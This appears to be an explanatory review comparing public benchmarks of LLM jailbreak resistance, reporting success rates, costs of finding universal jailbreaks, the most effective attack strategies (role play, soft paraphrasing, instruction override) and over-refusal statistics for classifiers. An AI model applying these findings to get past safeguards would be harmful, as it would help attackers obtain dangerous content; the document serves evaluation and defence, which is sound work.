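Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index for 56 models in December. The index combines five evaluations, including FORTRESS-AA, which appears to build on the benchmark by Knight and colleagues, and a test of common adversarial techniques. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open models locally without classifiers. A closed model's score can therefore reflect its external safeguards, while an open model's score depends on its training. The scores reasonably represent what a motivated attacker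 would face, but they don't show which company trained the safer model.

The index averages the refusal rate on harmful requests with the answer rate on harmless ones, giving more weight to refusals. Models that behave very differently can therefore get the same score. For example, if the refusal rate counted twice as much as the answer rate, a model that refused 98% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 92, as would a model that refused 90% and answered 96%.

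Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a jailbreak succeeds in one attempt. Its tests on chemical and biological weapons cover 54 models. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% for chemical misuse and 2.9% for biological misuse, and Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and 6.2%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't check them.

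Gray Swan gets many of its attacks from public competitions. In the one that ended on November 27, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model's safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded at least once. If every message had the same 2.8% chance, anyone who sent a few hundred would almost certainly have succeeded. Some participants may have sent very few, but skill probably mattered too, so the success rate per attempt depends partly on who is attacking.

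### The cost of a reusable jailbreak

The nonprofit FAR.AI estimates what an attacker would have to spend. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 methods. Software chose 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. The team tried the methods on requests about five kinds of threat: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. A method counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of these areas.

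| Model (July 2026) | Universal among 1,000 random methods | Universal among 500 expert methods | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

To limit the cost of testing all 1,500 methods, the researchers first tried each on eight requests per area and dropped those that worked on fewer than four. They tested the remaining methods on 24 new requests and then on the full set. The average cost in the table is the total spent on random methods divided by the number of universal methods found.

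A second estimate models an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and tests methods in turn:

$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per attempt} \times \text{methods tried} \times \text{attempts per method}$$

The second estimate also corrects for methods that are near-duplicates of one another. It puts the cost at $102–206 for Grok 4.5 and $307–581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the subject and excluding biology, where random search found nothing. For cyber requests on Grok, FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24, while the second estimate is $206. The dollar amounts depend heavily on how they are calculated, but the order of the models didn't change in any of the researchers' checks.

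For the two strongest models, FAR.AI reports a cost of more than $14,200, a statistical lower bound that depends on how many methods the team tried without success. It reports the same bound for biology on the two weaker models. The bound applies only to random search through this collection of techniques, so a skilled attacker or a different kind of search might find a jailbreak for less. According to the announcement, passing the test doesn't certify a model as secure.

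Checked against 600 human labels, the graders wrongly passed 2.3% of failures and missed 23.6% of successes. If they missed successes evenly, a method that actually worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, too low to count as universal. In biology they missed a third of successes, so under the same assumption even a method that always worked would score about 67%. The misses can't be entirely even, because ten expert methods passed the threshold in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the lack of universal biology jailbreaks on the newer Grok and on Gemini is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

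Missed successes are less likely to explain the results for Claude and GPT, because people checked 200 responses from earlier models in those two families and found no successful jailbreaks. FAR.AI had helped test versions of Anthropic's classifiers, so Anthropic may already have known about some of the techniques.

Timm and colleagues measure how much each technique adds to the success rate by comparing the random methods that include it with those that don't. This comes close to measuring the effect of format, but the public report identifies some of the techniques only by number, so readers can't tell whether the few that work across models and subjects are encodings, stories or something else. FAR.AI has also reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct requests but with up to 99.4% of requests in an indirect format.

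### Single prompts and conversations

Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection. They sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models. Across the same models, they also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could react to the model's replies. Success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single prompts and from 7.9% to 88.3% for multi-turn attacks.

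| Model | Single prompt | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

For eight of the 15 models, results on single prompts and in multi-turn conversations differed by more than 15 percentage points. Five of the eight did worse in conversations, and three, all from Amazon, did better. Gemini 3 Pro ranked well ahead of Nova 2 Lite on single prompts but behind it in conversations.

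The gaps don't measure the effect of conversation alone. Conley and Chang compared the same models in both tests but don't report matching individual requests, so the multi-turn set may have been harder for some models and easier for others. The margins of error are probably too small, because each model faced about 466 multi-turn attacks from only about 97 conversations, and attacks within a conversation are likely to have similar outcomes.

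Of the public tests, this one gives the clearest results by format. Averaged over the models, success rates for the five multi-turn strategies ranged only from 20.0% for gradual escalation to 29.9% for role play. Within each strategy, the best and worst models were at least 79 points apart. Among single prompts, soft paraphrasing succeeded 29.2% of the time, the second-highest rate for any procedure. Obfuscation was less successful than direct attempts to override the model's instructions, which succeeded 23.7% of the time. These results broadly agree with the benchmarks in which readable reframings did best, although the researchers deliberately included many prompts with high success rates.

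The report describes its results as measurements of base models, by which it means models without the system prompts, filters and other controls of a finished product. Because all 15 models are closed, the researchers had to reach them through an outside service, and some of the provider's own safeguards may have been active. This table compares the four public tests:

| Test | Main measure | What it tests | Results by format |
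|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones | 56 models, the open ones without classifiers | Combined in the overall score |
| Gray Swan | Chance of a break in one attempt | 54 models | Single-turn and multi-turn attacks combined in the main scores |
| Timm and colleagues | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Four current models and their hosted safeguards | By technique, but with some names hidden |
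| Conley and Chang | Success rates for single prompts and conversations | 15 closed models, without a product's added controls | By strategy and procedure |

### The cost of refusing harmless requests

A system that refused everything would score perfectly on a test made only of attacks. Of the main measures in the table, only the Safety Index includes harmless requests. Anthropic's 2025 prototype, which had a 44% refusal rate, would probably have scored very well on the other three.

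An older test, XSTest, pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that are unsafe. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page covers 450 prompts and 81 models and marks the test as saturated, so it no longer separates the best models well. XSTest uses short questions, whereas a researcher or engineer is more likely to trigger a classifier during detailed technical work.

The improved classifiers from 2025 raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a refusal rate of 0.05% for their final system, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than the new design, such as different training data or thresholds.

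Because harmful requests are rare, most refusals can be mistaken even when the system blocks only 0.05% of requests. At that rate, it would block 500 requests in a million. If ten of the million were harmful and the classifier caught them all, the other 490 blocks would be errors. The figure of ten is only an illustration, because nobody has published the real share of harmful requests in this traffic.

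False alarms affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found a larger increase in them on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. A chemist could face frequent refusals from a product whose average false-alarm rate looks negligible. Evaluators can measure this difference by sending harmless technical questions in the same formats as the attacks.

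### Private methods and changing safeguards

Public tests depend on the attacks their designers know about and can afford to run. Timm and colleagues left out methods that repeatedly adjust a prompt based on the model's responses, because running them on every request would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such methods can be especially effective against the best-protected models, which are the ones that passed their test. Reward programs can persuade people to reveal private methods, but someone with a valuable jailbreak may prefer to keep it secret. Sharma and colleagues also paid for answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's, so participants had little reason to look for anything stronger.

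Safeguards can change soon after a test, too. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that safeguards are improving but vulnerabilities remain. The improvement is uneven even within one company. Expert methods produced ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model had as many or more in the other four areas. Developers can also adjust a classifier's threshold or a system prompt without renaming the model. Results are therefore easiest to interpret when evaluators report the date, service and settings, and repeat both the attacks and the harmless requests after each change.
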